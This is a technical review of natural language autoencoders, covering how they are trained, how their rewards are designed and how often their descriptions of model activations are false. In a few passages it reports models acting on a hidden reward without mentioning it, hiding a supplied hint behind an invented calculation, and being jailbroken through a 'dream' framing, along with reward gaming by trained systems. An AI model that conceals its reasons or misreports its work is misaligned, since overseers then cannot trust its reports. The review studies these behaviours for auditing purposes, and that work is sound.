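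The worse of the two runs on Qwen3.6-27B finished below the point where the better one began reinforcement learning. Some of the gap may come from differences in data or measurement, but anyone following the recipe should expect the result to depend heavily on the details.

The amount of data matters less. The run with normal seeds on Qwen2.5-7B used 20,000 documents and reached an FVE of 0.70. Anthropic used 100,000 documents for its own NLA on the same model, and the model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* reports 0.752, measured on the kind of text used in training.

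The false seeds gave a much worse start, but reinforcement learning made up nearly all of the difference. A description can therefore allow good reconstruction without being true, and a high FVE isn't evidence that a verbalizer's claims are accurate.

### What the training costs

For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours. The Activation Oracle for the larger Llama 3.3 70B took only 90 GPU-hours to train, though on newer H200s. Supervised training takes less compute because the text already exists and the model can process all of its tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer has to write every description token by token, and most descriptions are used for only one update.

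Developers may not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start an NLA from an early version of a Claude model and report that it also seems to work on the model's other versions, but they haven't studied this carefully.

### Chalnev's version

Chalnev borrowed the idea of a round trip from translation. A sentence translated into another language and back should end up close to the original, even if nobody has a correct translation for comparison. Chalnev applied this idea to activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B.

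Chalnev warm-started the verbalizer without descriptions, training it on about 50,000 examples that mixed LatentQA's questions with the task of predicting surrounding tokens. Chalnev then ran 4,000 steps of GRPO, with four descriptions of up to 128 tokens for each activation and the cosine as the reward. For vectors of length 1, this reward is equivalent to Anthropic's squared error, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding a constant doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Chalnev measured the KL penalty against the original Qwen3-8B, so the penalty pulled the verbalizer toward ordinary text rather than toward a style of description.

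The reconstructor was a version of Qwen3-8B with a small set of added parameters. It took a weighted average of the vectors at all the description's tokens, with the weights learned in training, instead of using only the vector at the last token.

The rebuilt activations had a cosine of about 0.8 to the originals. For vectors of length 1, that corresponds to an FVE of at most 0.6, because the squared error is 0.4 and always guessing the average activation would give a mean squared error of at most 1. The FVE is lower if the layer's activations resemble one another. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5, for example, the FVE would be 0.2.

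To check whether the descriptions were specific, Chalnev had the verbalizer describe 1,000 activations and rebuilt an activation from each description. The original activation was the closest of the 1,000 to the rebuilt one in 95.7% of cases, and among the five closest in 99.1%. Guessing would pick the right original 0.1% of the time.

This is an impressive result for 128 tokens of text, but as Chalnev acknowledges, it is a weak test of the descriptions. The 1,000 activations come from different contexts, so a description that gets the topic and the last few words roughly right can be enough to pick out the right activation, even if the names and numbers are wrong. Denamganaï found the same pattern in two of Anthropic's released NLAs. Their descriptions were far more reliable for identifying the right conversation than for telling a true account of it from a similar false one.

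The warm starts probably explain much of why Chalnev's verbalizer mostly guessed at the nearby text, while Anthropic's descriptions are closer to commentary on it. Chalnev argues that the round trip reinforces whatever the verbalizer already does. If the verbalizer starts by writing descriptions, the reconstructor learns to use them, and they then earn more reward. The same happens with guesses at the original text, which practice at predicting tokens encourages. The reward doesn't favour commentary over guesses, so developers have to choose between them before reinforcement learning begins.

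Guesses about the original text may also score well because the reconstructor is a copy of the target and responds to that text in much the same way. Chalnev proposes replacing it with a separate model that generates activations. Such a model would lack this shortcut, but Chalnev doubts that it could learn to use text without bringing the shortcut back.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

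If a description captures something the target uses, editing the description and rebuilding the activation from the edited version should change what the target does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the rabbit couplet, whose first line ends in "grab it", using the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break.

The team edited this description by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor then built one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. Let Δ be the second minus the first. The team added this difference to the target's real activation h at the line break, and nowhere else:

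h → h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|

Here α sets the strength, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation. Adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour is called steering. Using the difference, rather than the rebuilt activation directly, leaves the real activation in place, so the target keeps any information the description missed. It also cancels any errors that the two reconstructions share.

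When α was at least 0.5, the lines stopped ending in "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count the steering as successful about half the time. Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in one of these two words, and some were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

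The team also tried replacing the real activation outright with the one built from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the model's rhyme planning. The weak result on Opus may therefore come partly from reading the wrong layer.

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of words into a direction that affects the target's output in the expected way. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan to write "rabbit". The edited description uses the word "mouse" many times, so Δ may make the target more likely to write about mice, whatever it was planning. The new lines support this explanation, because "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", and a model that had replaced one planned rhyme with another would presumably have chosen a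 word that rhymed.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that gives a reward for even numbers. Opus always gives an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward. According to the descriptions of the activation at the end of the line of code, even numbers earn a reward.

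The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, averaged the resulting differences over five descriptions, and added the average to the activation at that one token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't insert a number for Opus to repeat, so the steering can't have worked just by promoting a word from the edited text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures what the model believes about the reward before it chooses a number.

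*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation. The difference contains the content of the edit, so the target may respond to it as it would to a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the activation affects the choice, but it could represent the wording of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain kind of answer instead of a belief, since all three would react to the steering in the same way.

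The weaker reading fits the evidence better. Opus's behaviour in this test also changes with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface. Both experiments support a causal link between the rebuilt directions and the target's output, but they don't establish whether the words in a description correctly name what the target represents.

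## Keeping descriptions short, readable and useful for prediction

Developers want an NLA's descriptions to be quick to read, understandable, and useful for predicting what the target will do, as well as to allow accurate reconstruction. They can pursue these goals by restricting what the verbalizer writes, adding terms to the reward, or rewarding something other than reconstruction.

### Limiting length or charging for it

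Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation. At that rate, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens, and they consider anything much longer impractical.

The published NLA recipe requires descriptions to stay under 500 tokens (128 in Chalnev's version) but doesn't penalize length below that limit, so an extra sentence raises the reward if it improves reconstruction even slightly. The prompt for the seed descriptions limited Opus to 150 to 200 words, which is usually fewer than 300 tokens, so the descriptions probably got longer during reinforcement learning.

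The alternative is to charge a price γ for each token:

reward = −error − γ × (number of tokens)

Suppose the verbalizer writes one description with 120 tokens and an error of 0.40, and another with 30 tokens and an error of 0.50. The longer one lowers the error by 0.10 but uses 90 more tokens, so it gets a higher reward only if the per-token penalty γ is below 0.10 / 90, or about 0.0011. When γ is 0.001, the longer description's reward is slightly higher (−0.52 against −0.53), but when γ is 0.002, its reward is lower (−0.64 against −0.56).

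The right length penalty depends on how developers measure the error. With the logarithmic reward that Anthropic used, reducing the error from 0.50 to 0.40 raises the reward by log(0.50 / 0.40) = 0.22, so the break-even penalty for 90 extra tokens rises to about 0.0025 per token. Reducing the error from 0.20 to 0.10 raises the reward by 0.69, which would justify 280 extra tokens at the same penalty, although the error again falls by 0.10. A fixed penalty would therefore allow longer descriptions as reconstruction improved.

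Under GRPO, once the descriptions of an activation have nearly equal errors, a price on length largely decides which ones become more probable.

Extra words can also earn reward without adding information. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition model whose reward ignored synonyms. The model wrote long lists of emotion words because extra words were not penalized and raised the chance of matching the correct answer. *AffectGPT-RL* tests three penalties, each equal to 1 until the answer is longer than the reference answer. For an eight-word answer and a four-word reference, they equal 0.2, 0.5 and 0.67, from strictest to loosest. A verbalizer has no reference description during reinforcement learning, so a per-token penalty is easier to apply.

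Penalizing length can make text shorter without making it easier to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models could choose between a longer and a shorter phrasing of the same thing. Without a KL penalty, any length penalty led every run to choose the shorter phrasing every time. With a KL penalty, the preference grew more gradually as the length penalty increased. The preference also spread to similar constructions that weren't in the training. A verbalizer penalized for each token might drop the small words that make a sentence easy to follow before it drops any content.

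Shortening descriptions after training also lowered FVE substantially when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model compress them to two or three sentences. The loss might be smaller for a verbalizer that learned to write briefly from the start, because it could choose what to leave out.

### Why the writing gets worse

The KL penalty is the main way the NLA recipe keeps descriptions readable during reinforcement learning. It keeps their vocabulary, grammar and layout close to those of the seeds, but it doesn't ensure that a description makes sense as a whole, because a sentence can be typical of the seeds and still contradict the one before it.

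In the Claude NLAs, writing quality fell steadily during training, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't find surprising because they never rewarded good writing. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports the same decline in NLAs for three open models. A judge model read each description without the original text and counted three kinds of defect: unclear or unfinished sentences, statements that conflict with each other, and repetition or filler. Defects became more common as FVE rose. The retrained NLAs ended with about 1.4 to 1.6 defects per description. Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had 2.45, and its three larger ones had between 1.7 and 2.

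One example from that study suggests how the reward can produce incoherent text. The original text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description calls him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Two of these surnames share several letters with the real one, and three guesses may bring the reconstructor closer to the original activation than one would. The verbalizer is not penalized for contradicting itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that FVE dropped substantially when a model rewrote descriptions to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims, so the contradictions evidently carried some information about the activation.

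Developers can reduce the damage by changing how they score reconstruction. Leaving out the logarithm seems to help, though Anthropic published no figures for the improvement. The logarithm may do harm by giving the description with the lowest error an even larger share of the update, however badly written it is. In the study of the three open models, Flow-NLA, which rewards descriptions for helping a model remove noise from activations, produced fewer writing defects than the standard recipe.

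### An early attempt to reward good writing

Developers could also reward readability directly. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) did this for news summaries, without human-written summaries to imitate. Its method resembles an NLA in that it rewards a summary for what another model can recover from it.

The team blanked out the 15 most distinctive words in an article and gave a second model the summary and the remaining text. Coverage is the share of blanked-out words that this model fills in correctly, minus the share it gets right with no summary. (It got 33% right with no summary at all, so the subtraction matters.) A third model, trained on news, scores fluency by how probable the summary's wording is. The total is

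summary score = 5 × coverage + 1 × fluency

Without the fluency term, the reward would not favor sentences over a list of keywords. Laban and colleagues controlled length with a limit instead of a penalty, and trained separate summarizers with limits of 10, 24 and 46 words. With a limit of 10, the summaries grew to an average of 9.7 words, as expected when words below the limit carry no penalty.

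The summarizer still learned to score well with bad writing. It repeated phrases, ran up to the word limit in the middle of a sentence, and forced articles into a single template, "X talks with Y about the Z", often inventing facts to fit. The team penalized each of these faults with a rule that subtracted 2 from the score. The template rule applied when any word appeared at the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries. After training with these rules, only 2% to 5% of summaries broke any given rule.

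On average, the summaries scored higher than human-written ones on both coverage (0.404 against 0.392) and fluency (0.627 against 0.612). But when Laban checked 200 of them by hand, 24% contradicted the article and 18% contained an ungrammatical sentence. This kind of fluency score measures how predictable the wording is, so it is also lower for correct but unusual writing. For example, a genuine headline about a footballer's transfer scored only 0.16.

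Laban and colleagues froze the two scoring models because training them together with the summarizer could have let the models "coordinate and cheat". NLA training carries that risk, since the reconstructor keeps adapting to what the verbalizer writes. Scoring writing quality with a separate, frozen model would at least keep the standard for good prose fixed while the two train.

### Rewarding explanations that predict people's choices

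An activation contains many details that have little effect on what the target model does next, but rewarding reconstruction encourages descriptions to include them. Rewarding correct predictions of the model's behaviour would instead favour details that affect it.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried this with people instead of neural networks. In one of their problems, people choose between $27 for certain and a gamble that pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10%. About 71% of people took the gamble. Qwen2.5-7B had to reason about the problem in writing and then predict that percentage. Its main reward was

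1 − |predicted share − actual share|

so a prediction of 60% would earn 0.89. Invalid probabilities earned nothing. The model could gain another 0.5 by giving exactly one prediction in the required format and putting it after the reasoning. It wrote 12 answers to each problem, with up to 1,024 tokens each, and GRPO reinforced the better ones.

On 1,462 new problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning had a mean squared error of 0.0148, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Supervised training on the percentages alone gave 0.0144, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't improve the predictions and took much more computation, but it produced a written explanation with each one. Length wasn't penalized, and the answers settled at 500 to 650 tokens.

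The explanations mostly compared the options' average payoffs and mentioned people's dislike of risk. To check that the explanations depended on the data, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary chooser that always takes the higher average payoff. The explanations then focused on calculating payoffs, as they should, but still occasionally mentioned risk aversion, perhaps because the prompt still referred to human choices.

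The reward depends only on the final number, and the same model writes both the explanation and the number, so the model could predict well for reasons it never writes down. Zhu and colleagues tested this, partly by swapping the reasoning between the original and trained models, and concluded that better reasoning contributed to better predictions. A stricter design would have a separate model predict from the explanation alone.

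The method also depends on what the model can already do. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, reinforcement learning did significantly worse than supervised training, and the model failed to calculate the average payoffs in its explanations. Zhu and colleagues doubt that this kind of training can produce a theory the model doesn't already contain, and verbalizers have the same limit.

### Predicting a model's behaviour from a few concepts

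*Predictive Concept Decoders*, from Transluce, applies the idea to a language model, using a list of concepts instead of free text. One component takes an activation from Llama 3.1 8B and keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A copy of Llama then answers a question using those concepts, without access to the activation. The first component isn't given the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

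Training starts with ordinary web text. The copy of Llama receives the concepts for a passage of 16 tokens and predicts the next 16. The team can train both components by gradient descent because it doesn't have to sample words between them. The team then freezes the concepts and trains the copy to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status. Afterwards, another model labels each concept using texts in which that concept is strong.

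On question types it hadn't trained on, the system eventually matched a LatentQA-style reader that sees the whole activation. In a harder test, the team tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The 16-concept version recognized the harmful request half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. With a more complicated trick, however, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the system's success rate, so a short list can evidently leave out information the reader needs.

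In another test, the team gave Llama the answer to a difficult question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation. The concept-based system was much more likely to reveal the hint, but the version without the restriction again did best.

The concepts became easier to label with more training data, but the improvement levelled off at around 100 million tokens. An SAE with 50 active features, trained on the same data to reconstruct activations, eventually produced features that were easier to label. The team suspects that predicting text may be too easy a task to teach the system many distinct concepts.

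Information that helps another model make predictions isn't always clear to a person. When the target model had been told that its user was male, the active concepts included one labelled as the token "Jeff" and another as the name "Luis". The copy of Llama can use these to infer the user's gender, but a person reading the labels might think the conversation was about someone named Jeff.

### Combining the goals in one reward

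Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, published a reward that includes usefulness, readability and length. They trained Qwen 3.6 27B to point out features of a text that help people judge whether an AI wrote it. The reward is

log q − 0.04 × KL − 0.001 × (number of tokens)

where q is the probability that a person who reads the explanation will judge correctly. A small model estimates q after learning from 21,263 decisions by real people. An extra 100 tokens costs 0.1, so it pays off only if it raises q by about a tenth, for example from 0.50 to 0.55.

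In a new experiment, people were right 63.8% of the time with these explanations, compared with 50.2% when they saw only the text. When Shu and colleagues instead trained the small model on decisions by a language model simulating a person, accuracy was only 55.2%. The language model was a poor stand-in because it could already spot AI writing. With the original, untrained explanations, it was right 76.4% of the time, while people were right 51.3%. The same problem arises whenever a model scores a verbalizer's descriptions, since the model may understand text that wouldn't help a person.

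A similar reward for an NLA could look like this:

R = −|h − ĥ|² + a·P + b·W − c·n

P is the share of questions about the target's behaviour that a separate model answers correctly from the description, W is a judge's score for the writing, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of tokens. This formula is an illustration, not a published method. The table applies it to five invented descriptions of one activation, with a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and c = 0.0005.

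| Description | Error | P | W | n | R | Wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear account of the main points | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 120 | −0.23 | The weights stay as they are |
| Long list of conflicting guesses | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 400 | −0.35 | b and c are 0 |
| String of keywords | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 | −0.35 | c is 0.002 |
| Polished generalities | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 30 | −0.52 | b is 1.5 |
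| "The model will refuse" | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 8 | −0.46 | a is 2 |

The clear description scores highest with the original weights, but changing them can make any of the others score highest. Without a length penalty or a reward for good writing, the verbalizer scores best by listing many guesses, as in the three names for one performer. If the length penalty is too large, it scores best by writing keywords that only another model could interpret.

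A high weight on writing quality favours descriptions that are pleasant to read but say little. Bazzani and Mossing found that rewarding true claims throughout training had a similar effect, making the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

Rewarding prediction too heavily encourages the verbalizer to give the answer without describing the activation. It might even work out the answer itself from what it can infer about the text. Shu and colleagues' format didn't allow an explicit verdict, but a judge model classified 81.4% of their explanations for AI-written texts as pointing to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from hinting at the answer. Developers could make this harder for a verbalizer by hiding the questions, as Transluce did, and by asking about many different behaviours,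 so that no single answer covers them all.

Adjusting the weights can't remove these problems entirely, because adding scores always lets a large gain on one goal make up for a failure on another. Developers could instead set minimum standards, for example by giving the lowest reward to any description that contradicts itself. Zhu and colleagues' zero reward for invalid probabilities works this way. Such standards are harder to apply to prose, because a judge model has to decide what counts as a contradiction and the verbalizer can learn which ones the judge misses.

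## Checking whether the rewarded claims are true

The run with false seeds showed that an NLA can rebuild activations well from descriptions that aren't true. Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reward can't establish that a description is true, because a text can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does.

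### Identifying an activation without describing it

Suppose a description links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the listed words alone. If so, deleting the remark about bad news won't change the reward. Replacing it with a false remark, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will change the reward only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt vector.

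A true description can also leave out what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both phrases refer to Texas, so a reconstructor that recovered only that reference would score them equally. But if a user has asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only "the state where Dallas is" shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had tested this step in Claude Haiku 3.5 by replacing the features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what those features do, the replacement probably wouldn't have produced that answer.

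Claims about a model's reasoning sometimes affect reconstruction. When the Anthropic team changed "reward" to "penalty" in its descriptions, the rebuilt activation changed enough to alter Opus's choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that training rewards a word for its effect on the rebuilt activation, so a false word with the same effect gets the same reward.

The reward doesn't guarantee that a description is true. How much this matters depends on how often false wording earns as much reward as true wording, which argument alone can't settle. The way the reward works does suggest where to expect errors. Words about the wrong subject should move the vector a long way and lower the reward a lot, whereas swapping one king's name for another's should lower it only slightly.

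### How often descriptions are wrong

Anthropic's results fit this pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the checkable claims and compared each one with the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the text supported 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage doesn't mention.

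Lek, Xia and colleagues found much higher error rates in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into separate claims and marked each one as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or unsupported. It had to quote the relevant passage to mark a claim as supported or contradicted. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, the share of contradicted or unsupported claims was 93% for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma 3 12B, and 76% for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. These claims took up more than half of the descriptions' tokens.

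The same descriptions were still informative. Given only the description, a model picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. It also correctly answered 79% to 86% of simple classification questions about properties such as the text's topic, sentiment and tense.

A harder test used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge had to answer a question whose answer differs between them, such as who lent the book, using a description of either the right text or the other one. Without a description, it performed at chance. With the right description, the typical probability it gave to the correct answer was roughly 60% to 67% after the warm start and 68% to 82% late in training. The other text's description also misled the judge more as training went on, which accounted for most of the growth in the gap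 between results with the two descriptions. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make descriptions more specific, which helps when the details are right but gives them more ways to be wrong.

### Why the error rates differ

The studies also disagree about whether descriptions become less accurate during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, though they had reason to expect it to fall, because deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation rose as FVE rose. In Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of true claims in the normal run fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end.

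Part of the difference probably comes from the target models. Opus 4.6 is far more capable than any of the open models, and a verbalizer starts as a copy of its target. Among Anthropic's released NLAs, the two largest had the lowest error rates, although they also differ in model family and layer.

Judges differ in strictness too. Lek and colleagues count a claim as an error if the text neither states nor implies it, even when nothing in the text contradicts it. Zhang and Turner asked Claude Opus 4.8 to be lenient with partial credit and to skip claims it couldn't decide. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's judge, sometimes put claims in the wrong category. Judges could reasonably disagree about a claim that uses the Korean title "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" when the text cites the same work by its English name, the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty.

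Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of claims. At Anthropic's rates, a description with three claims about themes and one about a detail would be 54% accurate on average, while one with one theme and three details would be 34% accurate. If training replaces themes with details, overall accuracy falls even if neither kind of claim becomes less reliable.

Lek and colleagues' headline result needs a further qualification because its correlations with FVE (0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for the Swiss model Apertus) use an index that averages the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects. Writing defects increased greatly, so they account for some of the correlation. The share of unsupported claims rose by no more than 11 points, and most claims were already unsupported after the warm start. The evidence better supports the conclusion that training on reconstruction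 doesn't reduce false claims. Whether it adds many seems to depend on the model and the setup.

All these rates are for claims about the text. None of the studies could check claims about what the model was thinking, which auditors most want to rely on. Šekrst and Geld recommend treating the measured error rate as a minimum for those claims. This is a sensible precaution, but they point out that the two kinds of claim may not be wrong equally often.

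### Training on bad seeds

Zhang and Turner changed only the seeds in several runs, including the one with false seeds, to find out which of the seeds' faults reinforcement learning would remove.

In the simplest experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every seed with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato the Elder. They chose an opinion that Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions, but the sentence disappeared in fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, or 12% of the run. Zhang and Turner think this happened because descriptions couldn't exceed 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor. The sentence also came last, so a verbalizer that simply wrote longer paragraphs would have run out of tokens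 before reaching it.

A second experiment rules out that explanation for at least some unwanted content. Claude wrote seeds that expressed a love of Carthage in every point. One, for example, compared a half-finished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. At the end, two out of 1,000 still mentioned it, neither with any sign of affection, and one of those referred to Carthage College.

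Both experiments are reassuring about habits that a writer repeats whatever the activation contains. Reinforcement learning will tend to remove an opinion or flourish of this kind, even though the KL penalty favors staying close to the seeds. Claude wrote all the seeds, but the same reasoning should apply to people. Reinforcement learning may keep an opinion that varies with the text, because the reconstructor can use it.

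The third experiment tested false content by having Claude work out what a model would need to predict the next token, then write something related but completely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the materials included glue. It still correctly quoted the last word of the text, "wheat", as it almost always did.

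The verbalizer learned to imitate the false seeds almost as easily as the normal ones, with a loss of 1.43 compared with 1.39. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in FVE, but almost none of the claims became true:

| Seeds | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
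| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody can check whether it is true of the activation. By that measure, the verbalizer trained on false seeds was wrong 99.3% of the time.

The test text about strength training breaks off in the middle of the word "exercise". The verbalizer with normal seeds described marketing for exercise equipment for elderly people with disabilities, and the one with false seeds described a book about designing exercise programs. Nearly all the details in both descriptions were made up, but both correctly included the final fragment, "exer".

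The final fragment may be the main reason false descriptions work. Earlier research had found that deleting the last of a description's three paragraphs, which is about the final token, ruins reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. Zhang and Turner therefore trained another NLA on seeds that contained only the last paragraph. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, compared with 0.70 after 780 steps for the NLA trained on full seeds.

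This helps to explain why the normal run became less truthful. If the first two paragraphs hardly affect the reward, reinforcement learning does little to keep them accurate, and the KL penalty preserves only their style. Careful seeds, whether people or models write them, are therefore not enough to keep the descriptions accurate. The result also suggests that developers could drop the general paragraphs from the seeds and lose little FVE, but they would lose the themes, which are the most reliable part of Anthropic's descriptions and often the most useful to a reader.

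Zhang and Turner suggest that the FVE may also be high because Claude's inventions depend on the text in a regular way, so that a reconstructor can learn to work back from them. For example, if Claude tends to replace a Latin American craft with a Portuguese one, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portuguese" as a clue to Latin America, even though the word would mislead a person reading the description.

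A later, quick run replaced the seeds with quotations of the last 64 tokens of the text. The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the exact tokens, but the full round trip reached only 0.19 because the verbalizer was so bad at recovering them. Reinforcement learning raised the round-trip FVE to 0.67, about the same as a new baseline run. After this training, the verbalizer invented "quotations" in roughly the right style. For a text about a paleo diet, it produced a rambling passage about low-carbohydrate recipes that correctly ended in "macaron". For an ancient Greek passage about learning from one's enemies, it produced a solemn passage about friendship.

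Commentary, quotation and fiction can all earn nearly the same reward, so seeds have a lasting influence on which one the model produces. These results come from one small, fairly old model and a small dataset. Anthropic's Opus NLA was far more accurate despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so the proportions may not carry over to larger models.

### Sorting the true claims from the false

A high error rate would matter less if readers could tell which claims to believe. To help identify them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if the NLA invents new details at each token, but neighbouring activations are similar, so some mistakes will recur too.

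Another experiment used the reconstructor to check individual claims. It deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, deleting true claims increased the error most, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated false claims. These differences were noisy for single descriptions, so the method is a weak check on any one claim.

Šekrst and Geld interpret this ordering as evidence for their argument. If the reconstructor measured truth, related and unrelated false claims should do equally badly. The ordering makes more sense if the reconstructor measures closeness, since true claims about a text are usually the closest. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the test provides no evidence on claims about the model's thinking.

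Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims instead of deleting them. A model replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a false alternative and left the rest of the description unchanged. Dingeto counted a claim as "grounded" if replacing it made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Only about 2% of claims passed (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold), although the descriptions as a whole allowed good reconstruction.

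The true figure is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. When Dingeto knew a topic was in the activation, the test detected it only 28% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the model that rewrites the claims. Only 68% of one commercial model's edits were clean, and it often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims appear grounded. Dingeto used an open model that made clean edits 99% of the time.

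Many of the details may be missing from the activation. Dingeto fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a particular piece of information in a vector. After correcting for guessing, the probes recovered specific facts about the text from a single activation only about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% for the text's general topic. A verbalizer can only leave out or guess facts that are missing from the activation.

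Choosing among several descriptions doesn't help much either. When a judge with access to the truth picked the best of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%. Dingeto also rewarded a verbalizer directly for grounded claims. Its reward rose, but it did no better on the independent test because it had only learned to divide its sentences differently.

For claims about a model's thinking, Šekrst and Geld propose a test based on Anthropic's steering method. If editing a claim doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the reward is no evidence for the claim, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If the edit does change the activation, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the original and edited rebuilt activations, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. As in the rhyme experiment, the steering may work just by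 promoting words from the edited text. The test is also hardest to apply to hidden goals and deception, because an auditor often doesn't know what behaviour to expect.

### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues looked for the fault in the reward itself. Suppose that a description z fits several possible activations, all of length 1, and let m be their average. The reconstructor has to commit to a single vector u, also of length 1. For vectors of this length, the squared error is 2 − 2 h·u, where h·u, the dot product of the activation h and u, is their cosine. Averaging over all the activations that fit z gives 2 − 2 m·u. This is smallest when u points in the same direction as m, so that m·u equals the length of m:

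minimum average error = 2 − 2|m|

Even a perfect reconstructor's average error therefore depends only on m. A description that gives correct information about the activation but leaves m unchanged gets no extra reward on average.

In a two-dimensional example, the activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The average, m, is zero, so the minimum error is 2. A description that correctly calls the activation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the minimum error is still 2.

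Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added. The reconstructor has to predict the noise, which amounts to recovering the original activation. The description can help by ruling out some of the possible originals that are consistent with the noisy copy.

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that points right but that noise has moved to (0.55, 0.5). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction. Right and up are almost equally good candidates for the original activation. Without a description, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), a compromise between the two, with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best estimate to about (0.91, 0) and cuts the squared error to 0.008.

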